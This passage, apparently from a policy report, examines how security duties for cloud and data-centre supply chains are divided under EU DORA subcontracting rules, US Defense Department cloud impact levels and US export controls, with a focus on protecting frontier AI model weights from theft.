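A provider may want to change the chain after a bank has approved it. The regulation requires the contract to set a "reasonable notice period" and to oblige the provider to announce any material change early enough for the bank to assess it. The provider may make the change only if the bank approves it or does not object before the period ends, so a bank that ignores these notices accepts every change by default.

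If the change exceeds the bank's risk tolerance, the bank must object before the deadline and ask for modifications. It may write into the contract a right to terminate in three cases:

- the provider makes the change despite the objection;
- the provider makes the change before the notice period ends, without approval;
- the provider subcontracts a critical service that the contract does not explicitly allow it to subcontract.

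The regulation doesn't specify a notice period in days, and notice can shrink as it passes up a chain. Suppose the building owner gives the server operator 60 days' warning that it will replace its security firm. If the server operator takes 25 days to tell the cloud company, which takes another 25 to tell the bank, the bank has 10 days left. A bank that wants 30 days has to make sure the contracts further down the chain allow for these delays.

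### What the Commission removed

The supervisors had wanted more. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft regulatory technical standards for ICT subcontracting under DORA* (2024) contained an additional article, Article 5, on the chain itself. It would have required the bank's contract to:

- identify the chain of subcontractors behind a critical service and keep that list up to date;
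- let the bank monitor the risks that arise from those subcontractors, relying on the provider's information where appropriate;
- let the bank assess whether a long or complex chain would hinder its own monitoring or its regulator's supervision;
- let the bank obtain information about the provider's contracts with its subcontractors, and about relevant performance indicators.

On 21 January 2025 the Commission rejected the draft. DORA had asked the supervisors to specify the conditions for subcontracting, and the Commission considered that rules on monitoring the chain exceeded that legal mandate. In their reply, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted the deletion of these rules and pointed out that DORA and the rules on the register of information still contain duties concerning subcontractors.

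The Commission's text is also softer elsewhere. Under the draft, banks were not to rely exclusively on a provider's risk assessment of its own subcontractors. Under the final version, a bank may do so but remains responsible for complying with the law. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected financial institutions to welcome the removal of Article 5, but warned regulators to consider how the removal would affect their other proposed requirements.

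A recital in the final regulation still calls it "essential" for firms to identify the overall chain behind critical services. Recitals explain a law's purpose, so this statement is weaker than the contract clause that the Commission deleted.

### Should a bank trace every link?

The industry had objected to the draft from the start. AFME, a trade group for banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, argued that monitoring the entire chain was impractical and would divert staff from where the real risk lies. In a separate paper, AFME asked that duties depend on how material a subcontractor is, and that firms not have to record its exact position in the chain, because mapping the chain is difficult and depends on other companies. The derivatives industry group FIA (2024) made a similar complaint about diverted resources.

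The supervisors' consultation drew 116 replies. Most respondents thought that the provider should monitor its own subcontractors, and that making the bank do it might dilute the provider's responsibility. They doubted that providers would show commercially sensitive contracts to outsiders. Some noted that a single subcontractor may serve all of a cloud company's customers, so hundreds of banks could send it the same questions. Others feared that one bank's objection could hold up a change that benefited thousands of customers.

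The European Supervisory Authorities replied that DORA sets no limit on the number of links in a chain, so that firms can benefit from innovative services, but a firm must be able to monitor the whole chain. They reasoned that a firm chooses to use subcontracted services for a critical function, so it should bear the responsibility. The supervisors considered letting firms monitor only a limited number of subcontractors, but thought this could increase risk. They also rejected leaving monitoring entirely to providers, because that would be inconsistent with DORA. They did concede that firms should concentrate on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, meaning those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity.

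The industry has a strong argument against customers monitoring the whole chain, because a small insurer can't usefully supervise a dozen companies it has never dealt with, and its provider is better placed to do so. The argument against identifying the companies in the chain is much weaker, because a bank can't judge whether a supplier is material until it knows the supplier exists. A supplier's distance from the bank is also a poor guide to its importance. The building owner in the example is the furthest company from the bank but has physical access to the machines.

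### The register of information

DORA's register of ICT contracts gives banks a standard way to record the chain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's templates. Each supplier gets a rank based on its position in the chain. The company that signed the bank's contract is always rank 1, its subcontractor is rank 2, and so on. The bank records all its direct providers, but generally only those subcontractors that effectively underpin services for critical or important functions.

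Suppose the bank in the example runs its payment system on the rented servers, under a contract it has numbered CA-104. Its entries in the supply-chain template would look like this, with descriptions in place of the real identification codes.

| Field | Cloud company | Server operator | Building owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract reference | CA-104 | CA-104 | CA-104 |
| Type of service | S17 | S17 | S17 |
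| Supplier's code | Cloud company's code | Server operator's code | Building owner's code |
| Type of code | LEI | LEI | EUID |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Code of the company it supplies | Blank | Cloud company's code | Server operator's code |
| Type of that code | Blank | LEI | LEI |

The bank must ensure, through the cloud company, that each recorded subcontractor has at least one of two company identifiers, the international LEI or the European EUID. This gives the bank a legal reason to insist on the subcontractors' names.

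The building owner's row in the register records who supplies whom, but not what each company does. A reader can follow the codes from the building owner to the server operator, then to the cloud company and the bank. The contract reference, however, belongs to an agreement that the building owner never signed, because the register doesn't number contracts between suppliers. The service code is S17, for cloud infrastructure, rather than S07, for facilities and physical security, because all the companies in one chain must share the code of the service that the bank buys.

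A bank can fill this gap itself, because the rules let it add information in any format it chooses. It could attach a responsibility matrix with a column for each of the three suppliers.

Another template records the date of the last audit of a service that supports a critical function. Only audits by the bank, a group of customers or an auditor the bank appointed count, so a supplier's certificate is not enough. If nobody has carried out such an audit, the bank must enter 9999-12-31, which makes it hard to present a SOC 2 report as one.

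### Concentration and the October 2025 AWS outage

Each bank sees only its own supply chains, but regulators can compare registers from different banks. They can find a company that is at rank 3 in the chains of hundreds of banks, because each supplier has the same identifier in every register.

Official figures show heavy concentration among direct providers. The UK Treasury reported in 2022 that more than 65% of UK firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure in 2020. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported that AWS and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK customers' spending on infrastructure services. Spending figures understate dependence, because a bank that buys software from a company that runs on AWS also depends on AWS, but only the software company pays AWS.

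An outage on 20 October 2025 exposed some of these dependencies. According to Amazon's own account, it began in AWS's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service. A timing fault in the software that maintains DynamoDB's internet addresses left one address record empty, so programs could not find the database. Amazon restored the record in about three hours, but other services had failed in the meantime:

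- The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB, so customers could not start new virtual machines for much of the day. Machines that were already running kept going.
- Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, then took healthy machines out of use because their health checks were failing.
- Redshift, a data-analysis service, checked some users' permissions through Virginia because of a defect. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region were unable to run queries with those logins.

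Lloyds Banking Group and the British tax authority were among the organisations whose online services were disrupted. A perfect register would have given little warning, because all of these dependencies were inside one company. AWS would have filled a single row, and a bank with Redshift data in Germany would have had no reason to record that AWS checked its logins in Virginia. To find such a dependency, a customer has to ask the provider which internal services a product needs and where they run.

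### A documented chain for frontier compute

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is one of the better documented sites for frontier models. Lancium, an energy and data-centre company, developed the campus. In October 2024 the data-centre developer Crusoe announced a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to fund and own the first buildings. OpenAI later named Oracle as its cloud provider at the site. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia servers and that early training work was running on them.

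| Link | Company | Security duties in public documents | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | General commitments on protecting its models | Which controls it performs at Abilene |
| Contracted cloud | Oracle | Standard terms: Oracle secures the buildings, hardware and underlying systems; the customer secures its own workloads and access settings | Whether the OpenAI contract follows them |
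| Building owner | Crusoe's joint venture | None in the announcement, which covers finance, size and power | Who employs the guards, and who may enter the server halls |
| Campus developer | Lancium | None in the announcement | Any duties for the perimeter |

No separate GPU operator appears in these announcements, but some chains have one. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, disclosed in its 2025 share prospectus that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. A developer that rents from Microsoft could therefore have its weights on CoreWeave's machines, in a building that CoreWeave leases from somebody else. The prospectus does not identify whose models ran on those machines.

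The missing duties may well be set out in private contracts, and there are good reasons not to publish guard rotas or floor plans. But DORA does not require OpenAI to keep a register of the companies behind Oracle, because OpenAI is not a financial firm. The EU lists Oracle as a critical provider because of its importance to banks, and that oversight does not cover how Oracle guards an AI developer's weights. Outsiders can name the companies at Abilene but cannot tell which of them is responsible for preventing a technician from taking a drive out of the building.

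## Defense Department impact levels and classified hosting of frontier models

The US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, leaves less of its cloud security to private contracts than the companies at Abilene do. Before its staff can put sensitive information on a commercial cloud service, the Department assesses the service, and a designated official must accept the risk of using it. The Department's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) issues the rules, and some frontier models now run in clouds that follow them.

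### The four impact levels

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts information into impact levels by its sensitivity and the harm a security failure would cause. The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 and are separate from FedRAMP's impact levels. The table follows the January 2025 edition. CUI (controlled unclassified information) is not secret, but a law or government policy requires agencies to protect it.

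| | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Public, or internal with low sensitivity | CUI | CUI that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Classified, up to SECRET |
| Starting point | FedRAMP Moderate | FedRAMP Moderate plus Department controls | FedRAMP High plus Department controls | FedRAMP High plus Department controls and extra ones for classified systems |
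| Separation | As in FedRAMP | Strong virtual separation from other customers | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Dedicated, closed infrastructure in an approved building |
| Provider's staff with access | Any nationality | US persons, who include permanent residents | US persons | US citizens |
| Usual connection | Internet | Private link to the Department's unclassified network | Same as level 4 | Private link to its secret network |

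A provider must keep the Department's data in places under exclusive US jurisdiction and give the agency a list of every location where the data could be. DISA wants to prevent foreign governments from seizing the data, a risk France also addresses with its rules on ownership and location. A provider must also give six months' notice of a possible change of owner, so customers have time to retrieve their data and leave.

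The guide contradicts itself on separation at level 5. One passage permits logical separation, in which software keeps customers apart on shared machines, but the section on level 5 requires physical separation from non-federal customers. DISA noted there that the section was under review.

A cloud company can serve several levels from different sites. AWS has approval for level 2 in its ordinary eastern and western US regions, levels 4 and 5 in GovCloud, and level 6 in its Secret Region. DISA's guides do not cover information above SECRET. The intelligence agencies have their own approved clouds for that information.

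### Who approves a service and who secures it

The Department approves cloud use in two steps. An independent assessor tests the provider's service, then DISA's authorising official decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. Each authorisation covers one service, so a provider may need several. At impact level 2, FedRAMP approval is enough.

The second step concerns the mission owner, usually a programme manager who builds or runs a system on the service. The mission owner's own authorising official must accept the remaining risk before the system goes into use. As in FedRAMP, the system can inherit the provider's controls, but it also inherits any weaknesses that DISA accepted.

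DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires a service-level agreement that sets out who is responsible for security. It also gives a role to a cybersecurity service provider, which monitors and defends the Department's systems. On an infrastructure service at level 5, the main duties are divided as follows.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Secures the buildings, servers, storage, physical networks and hypervisors |
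| Mission owner | Secures its operating systems, applications and virtual networks; controls its encryption keys; writes the security terms into the contract |
| DISA's authorising official | Approves the cloud service and can revoke the approval |
| Mission owner's authorising official | Approves the system built on the service |
| Cybersecurity service provider | Monitors the system and the boundary of the Department's network, and helps to respond to attacks |

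The mission owner must bring in the cybersecurity service provider while designing the system, because that provider may need logs that the cloud company sells as an extra. If the mission owner buys the basic package and brings in the cybersecurity provider later, nobody may be collecting those logs.

DISA is also stricter with subcontractors than the EU's rules for banks are. If one company's software runs on a second company's servers in a third company's data centre, the relevant requirements apply to all three. The company with the Department's contract is responsible for complete compliance and must pass the security requirements down to the others. It may lose its authorisation if a cloud service it is built on loses one. But the rules do not specify which of the three companies reviews the data centre's visitor log, so the companies have to settle that in their contracts.

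### How duties change at higher levels

Suppose an Army office publishes maintenance manuals on a level 2 service. The office relies on the network protection and monitoring that the cloud company gives all its customers, and adds its own safeguards for the website.

If the office also keeps a sensitive spare-parts database at level 5, the database's traffic normally passes through a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring tools between the cloud and the Department's network. DISA is ultimately responsible for providing the access point on the unclassified network. The cloud company, the Army office or the cybersecurity service provider might notice an attack first, so DISA requires all three to investigate and respond together.

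The access point mainly protects the Department's network from an attacker who has broken into the cloud. It does not protect the database, so the Army office must secure that with its own firewalls and other defences. If the office rented a finished software service instead, the cloud company would protect the application.

At level 6, the government also takes over some of the checks on the cloud company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears the company's buildings and, with DISA, validates the assessor's report on an off-site service. The company generally needs a classified contract to get this clearance, so a newcomer usually cannot obtain level 6 approval before finding a customer.

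Staff rules have become stricter since the 2025 guide. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) reports that the 30 June 2026 edition makes a Tier 3 background investigation the baseline for provider staff with system access at levels 4, 5 and 6. The 2025 edition allowed a less demanding Tier 2 investigation for level 4 staff and some level 5 staff. The new edition treats everyone with system access as an administrator, and this could include support engineers and outside vendors. Providers can escort cleaners through a server room, but unvetted engineers cannot log in even with an escort.

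InfusionPoints, which sells help with these assessments, supports the aim but wants a gradual transition because providers cannot control how fast the government investigates their staff. The objection is fair, since providers are responsible for employing vetted staff but depend on the government to complete the vetting.

### Keys and caged servers

The guides are more specific than many responsibility matrices about who controls encryption keys. DISA expects mission owners to control their keys from creation to destruction, for example with a dedicated key device or a cloud key service that the NSA has evaluated. The mission owner can then make stored data unreadable by destroying the key, without the provider's help. If a service cannot offer this, the mission owner's authorising official must accept the risk.

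The second matter is physical space in a commercial building. DISA lets the Department treat equipment there as "virtually on-premises" if it meets certain conditions:

- The equipment and the systems that manage it serve only the Department or its community of users.
- The equipment is in a separate room, a cage or at least locked cabinets.
- An automated entry system admits only authorised people and records who enters and leaves.
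- The building's owner watches the outside of the space with cameras and an intrusion alarm.

DISA also recommends that the Department run its own cameras and motion alarms inside the space. A frontier developer could ask a host for the same arrangement, with the host guarding the outside of the cage and the developer monitoring the inside. A technician who removed a drive would then appear on recordings that the host did not control.

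### CMMC and the customer responsibility matrix

Defence contractors also keep CUI on their own systems, which the Department checks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The CMMC rule took effect in December 2024, and the Department began adding the programme to contracts in November 2025.

A contractor at CMMC Level 2 may keep CUI on a cloud service only if the service meets FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent standard. The contractor's assessment covers its own equipment that connects to the service. The contractor must document the requirements from the provider's customer responsibility matrix (CRM) in its security plan, or refer to them there. If the contractor uses an outside IT company that is not a cloud provider, it also needs a service description and a CRM from that company.

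For example, a parts manufacturer might store drawings on a cloud service whose CRM makes customers responsible for closing old accounts. The manufacturer has to include that duty in its plan. An assessor can then ask for evidence that the manufacturer closes the accounts, whereas a SOC 2 auditor would only assume that it does.

FedRAMP is phasing out its requirement that cloud providers write a customer responsibility matrix (CRM), but defense contractors will still need one from their providers unless the Department changes its rule. Contractors should ask for the CRM in their contracts.

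CMMC protects the government's information. A developer's commercial weights would not ordinarily count as CUI, so a host's CMMC certificate would not show that anyone had assessed how the host protects them.

### Frontier models in government clouds

Companies and the Department have announced several deployments at level 5 or above. The models may have changed since these announcements.

| Model | Announced by | Environment | Who runs the machines |
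|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Palantir, Anthropic and AWS, November 2024 | Palantir's level 6 platform, hosted on AWS | AWS |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic, June 2025 | Classified environments | Not stated |
| OpenAI's models | Microsoft, 2025 | Azure's government clouds, up to top secret | Microsoft |
| Gemini | Google, April 2025 | A disconnected version of Google's cloud, for secret and top-secret work | Google, the customer or a partner, depending on the arrangement |
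| Gemini for Government | Defense Department, December 2025 | GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, at level 5 | Google |

OpenAI also announced in January 2025 that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory belongs to the Energy Department, so DISA's impact levels do not govern it.

The announcements seldom mention weights, but a system's design can show where they must be. A disconnected cloud needs its own copy of the weights because it cannot send queries to a model hosted elsewhere. A model that runs on Venado also needs a local copy. At impact level 5, the weights could be in a cloud company's government region, and the Department would not need to hold a copy.

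Developers have given different accounts of what they can see and change on classified networks. In February 2026, OpenAI described an agreement to supply models for the Department's classified networks. It said it would provide them only through the cloud, run its own safety systems, update the classifiers that detect prohibited uses, and keep cleared OpenAI staff involved. In March, an Anthropic executive told a federal court that the company could not log in to the military's classified systems, see what users typed, or alter or disable Claude there. The executive said any update needed approval from the government and the cloud provider.

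Both companies had reasons to describe their access as they did. OpenAI was answering critics who feared that it had given up control over how the military would use its models. Anthropic was disputing the government's claim that it posed a supply chain risk. Both accounts could be accurate, because the contracts and systems may differ, but outsiders cannot check either account.

Nor does there appear to be a public record of:

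- which model versions run on which classified networks, and how many copies of the weights exist;
- who holds the keys to the stored weights;
- whether the developer receives logs showing who opened or copied them;
- who must delete the weights when a contract ends, and how the developer can confirm it;
- who pays if someone steals them.

### Does classified hosting solve the allocation problem?

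Classified hosting provides some of the assurance a developer needs about its host's security. Officials who can refuse approval examine the service and the system built on it, government investigators vet the staff, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) must clear the building. A commercial developer usually has to obtain such assurances through its own contract, and may have to rely on an auditor chosen by the host. Dedicated machines also remove the risk that another commercial customer will break in from the same hardware.

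But the Department designed these rules to protect its own information. DISA gives the Department ownership of data that its users place or create in a cloud service, unless the contract says otherwise. Weights that a developer or cloud company installs do not clearly fit this description. If the contract does not mention them, a mission owner might protect the questions its staff type and assume that the cloud company is protecting the model.

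The developer also becomes less able to check how well its weights are protected. On a commercial cloud, it can review its access logs and investigate an unusual download, but on a disconnected secret network it may have no logs and few employees allowed to investigate. The government may protect the weights better than the developer could, but the developer has to take that largely on trust. If the government trained a model further on secret data, the new weights would probably be classified, and the developer could not simply take them back.

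There is also the copy outside. Developers usually train a model on commercial machines before anyone installs it on a classified network, and they may keep selling it to the public from those machines. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is 5% at the commercial site and 0.5% in the classified cloud, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that someone steals at least one copy is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 5.5%

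These figures are invented, but the result does not depend on them. A second copy of the weights adds some risk however well the government guards it, and it does not protect the first. Classified hosting would reduce total risk only if the developer also moved the original to the classified site or improved security at the commercial one.

Moving the original would be difficult under the current rules. Level 5 services are for federal agencies and contractors working on their behalf. Level 6 services are for similar customers doing secret work, and only a provider with a federal contract can offer them. A developer therefore cannot simply rent level 6 machines to train a model for the public. It can write similar requirements into a commercial contract, such as vetted staff, a locked cage and its own cameras, but DISA and DCSA will not inspect the host for the developer.

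## Hosting conditions in export rules for AI chips and weights

A government can impose security requirements on commercial data centres if it controls something they need to buy. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and US law restricts where anyone may send them. A data centre abroad may therefore have to accept American conditions on its guards, staff and stored weights before it can get chips. In January 2025 the United States published detailed conditions of this kind but dropped them before any operator had to meet the security requirements.

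### How a chip licence creates security duties

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Sellers need a licence to export certain chips to certain destinations. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it on conditions about how the buyer will guard and use the chips. The controls still apply after delivery, so a buyer may also need permission to send the chips to another country. A buyer that breaks its conditions risks penalties and may not get any more chips.

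A licence usually covers a particular sale. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user (VEU), so that suppliers can ship to it without a new licence each time. The buyer gets faster deliveries and accepts more checks in return. BIS already ran a VEU programme for companies in China and India, and added data centres in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

### The 2024 programme for data centres

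The programme covered data centres in countries that needed a licence for advanced chips, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. An applicant had to describe:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from naming them;
- the physical and electronic security at each site, and the rules on which employees had access;
- its plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff checks and incidents;
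- how it would keep prohibited suppliers out of its supply chain.

Officials from several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, would review the application. The applicant's government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. If the officials approved, BIS would send the applicant a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions it had to meet.

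BIS set no minimum security standard and planned to tailor each letter to the risk. Its examples of conditions included barring people who worked for blacklisted companies and admitting US inspectors. Because there was no minimum standard, much of the first draft of an applicant's duties came from its own application. BIS treated the application as a continuing statement of fact, so a host that had described round-the-clock monitoring had to report any material change promptly.

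Twice a year, the operator had to report which chips it had received, how it was using them and who its customers were. BIS could change, suspend or revoke the authorisation. The agency expected only about ten applications.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was much broader. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and created the first US export control on model weights. The new control, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It covered only closed weights, not those a developer had made freely available to the public (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*).

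According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule allowed nearly unrestricted chip exports to 19 low-risk destinations, effectively banned exports to 25 embargoed ones, and limited the quantities that could go to all others.

BIS also split the 2024 authorisation into two types. A universal VEU, based in the United States or a close ally, could build data centres in many countries under one approval. A national VEU got approval for one country, and BIS limited how many chips it could receive.

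Universal VEUs had to keep most of their computing power in low-risk countries. An American company with a million identical chips could have installed at most 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the low-risk countries and at most 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

### What an operator had to secure and prove

BIS listed 19 conditions in an annex to the rule. The operator had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the baseline for US agencies' most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and nine other NIST controls. These controls included round-the-clock guards and tests in which people tried to break into the building. The server areas could not have windows.

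Several conditions dealt directly with the copying of weights, which the Cloud Security Alliance's Model Security controls mostly leave out. The operator had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, work out how fast each one needed to send data, and limit it to that rate.

If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow programming interface, such as one that accepts a question and returns the model's answer. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is:

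2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is about one megabit per second. Links between servers in a data centre are usually thousands of times faster, so the condition would have ruled out most ordinary ways of opening or copying the file. The operator would also have had to build a narrow route for loading the weights onto the chips.

The table sets out the main conditions. "Operator" means the company that held the authorisation.

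| Condition | Party bound | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Meet FedRAMP High and nine further controls | Operator | Yearly attestation from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor, available to BIS |
| Keep weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data can leave | Operator | Records kept for five years, which BIS could audit |
| Store weights only in permitted countries and facilities | Operator | The same records |
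| Vet staff and run an insider-threat programme | Operator | A vetting plan and the same records |
| Account for all advanced chips | Operator, including its parent and subsidiaries | Reports every February and August |
| Protect chips in transit | Operator, working with the chip supplier | Inspection on arrival; reports of theft, loss or tampering within 30 days |

Proof of compliance was weakest for some of the conditions that mattered most to a developer. The assessor's yearly attestation covered the NIST controls but not the dedicated devices, the data limits or the detailed vetting rules, so an operator could have received a clean attestation even if an interface leaked weights at full speed. For the conditions the attestation left out, BIS relied on the operator to monitor itself, report its own failures and open its records.

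The vetting rules barred anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country from entering the data centre unescorted. They also required extra checks on people who had worked for companies based in those countries. A developer could copy these rules into a contract, though employment law in some countries might limit what a host may ask.

Almost every row names the operator, so BIS always knew whom to hold responsible. But the operator could not have done all the work alone. If a developer rented the machines and wrote the software that answered users' questions, the operator would have needed the developer's help to review that software. If a landlord employed the guards, the operator would have needed the lease to require patrols. The annex did not divide this work among the companies, so they would still have needed their own responsibility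 matrix.

### The withdrawal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security and vetting conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to review the announcement, and GAO found that the promise to rescind the rule was not a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO considered the order not to enforce the rule to be itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

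BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed the control on weights and the data-centre VEU authorisation. Neither the 2024 programme nor the 2025 conditions now apply, and a developer no longer needs a licence under 4E091 to send closed weights abroad.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the old rule and deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation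 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The supplier must also tell buyers that they will need a licence if they later provide this much computing power to a restricted company.

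That last duty covers chips that are already installed. An operator that changes how it uses its machines may need authorisation even if it buys nothing new (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

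These conditions concern who uses the chips, so a host could check every customer's ownership and still leave a developer's weights on a poorly secured server. BIS can write security terms into an individual licence, but the general standard for weights it published in 2025 no longer applies.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients if reports are filed. Lawyers disagree about who must file them. Katten says the recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reports to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. A data-centre company and its supplier could rely on different summaries and each leave the reporting to the other.

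The new rule may not last either. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate remote access. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the question. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026, according to WilmerHale, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

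### Chip sales to the Gulf and China

The United States has also attached conditions to individual sales. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. US law normally keeps licence terms confidential, so outsiders cannot compare these requirements with the 2025 annex.

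In July 2026, the US government moved the United Arab Emirates into A:5, its most trusted export group (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the change opened the way for the Emirati government to get AI chips without a licence. Four months later, Holland & Knight reported that the November rule requires a licence for chips going to the Emirates unless the sale involves only preapproved companies. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the Emirates, so a buyer there would need to check the full text.

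In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports of certain chips to China and Macau, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. This gives BIS more opportunity to set conditions, because a buyer that expects a refusal has no reason to accept any.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to increase sales. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign customers. The order requires each package to include security measures for the models, but the companies propose those measures themselves. They must still follow the export rules.

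### The arguments over the 2025 conditions

BIS defended the Diffusion Rule on national security grounds. It warned that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also saw large benefits from spreading AI, as long as trusted companies ran it under secure conditions. The rule's security conditions were meant to limit the risks while preserving the benefits, by letting American chips and models go to places abroad that could protect them.

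Controls on chips alone would have left a gap in this plan. If someone steals a model from a data centre in a friendly country, the chips stay where they are and the host has broken no rule about customers or resale. The thief can then run the model on other hardware. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* argued after the withdrawal that the concerns behind the rule were as important as before. According to Mondaq, some AI companies had publicly supported the rule.

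Nvidia opposed the AI Diffusion Rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) describes objections from US allies and leaders of the American AI industry, who feared the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation. Other critics thought it would hold back American companies without solving the security problem.

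The Trump administration agreed with much of this. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and the Commerce Department objected in its announcement that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". If a country in the middle group could buy only a limited number of American chips no matter how well it guarded them, it had reason to be offended and to consider Chinese suppliers.

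Most of these objections concerned the worldwide licences, the country groups and the quantity limits. They are much weaker against the conditions on storing weights and vetting staff, although those would also have cost money. BIS could have dropped the quantity limits and kept a shorter security annex for the largest data centres. It had put everything into one rule, so the security conditions disappeared along with the parts that had angered allies.

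### How far the leverage reaches

Losing access to chips is a stronger threat than most sanctions available to customers. A host that loses a voluntary certificate can keep operating and look for less demanding clients, but without new American chips it will fall behind its competitors within a few years, and no contract with a developer can make up for that. BIS could also act without waiting for a theft, and could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide.

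But revocation mainly affects future deliveries, so a host that has already filled its building may accept the risk, especially if it doesn't plan to expand. BIS would also have to consider the host's customers, who could lose capacity they need. The developer whose weights were stolen would receive nothing from the revocation.

The duties also depend on the licence requirement. Under the 2024 rule, a buyer was no longer bound by the conditions on an item once that item stopped needing a licence. A government that relaxes its chip controls to please an ally can therefore also end a host's security duties, perhaps unintentionally. A developer should write the protections it needs into its hosting contract so that they survive such a change.

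The largest gap is inside the United States, where selling chips to a data centre is not an export, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. The 2025 annex applied to "all VEU data centers" and did not clearly exclude domestic ones, so a cloud company that wanted universal status might have had to improve its American sites too. A company that built only in the United States would have had no reason to apply. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could have received all its chips without BIS checking its security.

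## Who must protect frontier weights today

The United States has dropped its export conditions on storing weights, and the remaining rules mostly bind the companies that train frontier models. A company that only hosts someone else's model has few direct duties under these rules, though general laws still apply. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks, whatever their customers store. But a developer that wants its host to protect weights in a particular way has to put that in the contract.

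### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act calls these companies "providers", although in a hosting contract they are the customers. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety and security chapter covers models, not the products other companies build on them, and the Commission considers the chapter relevant to only a few developers.

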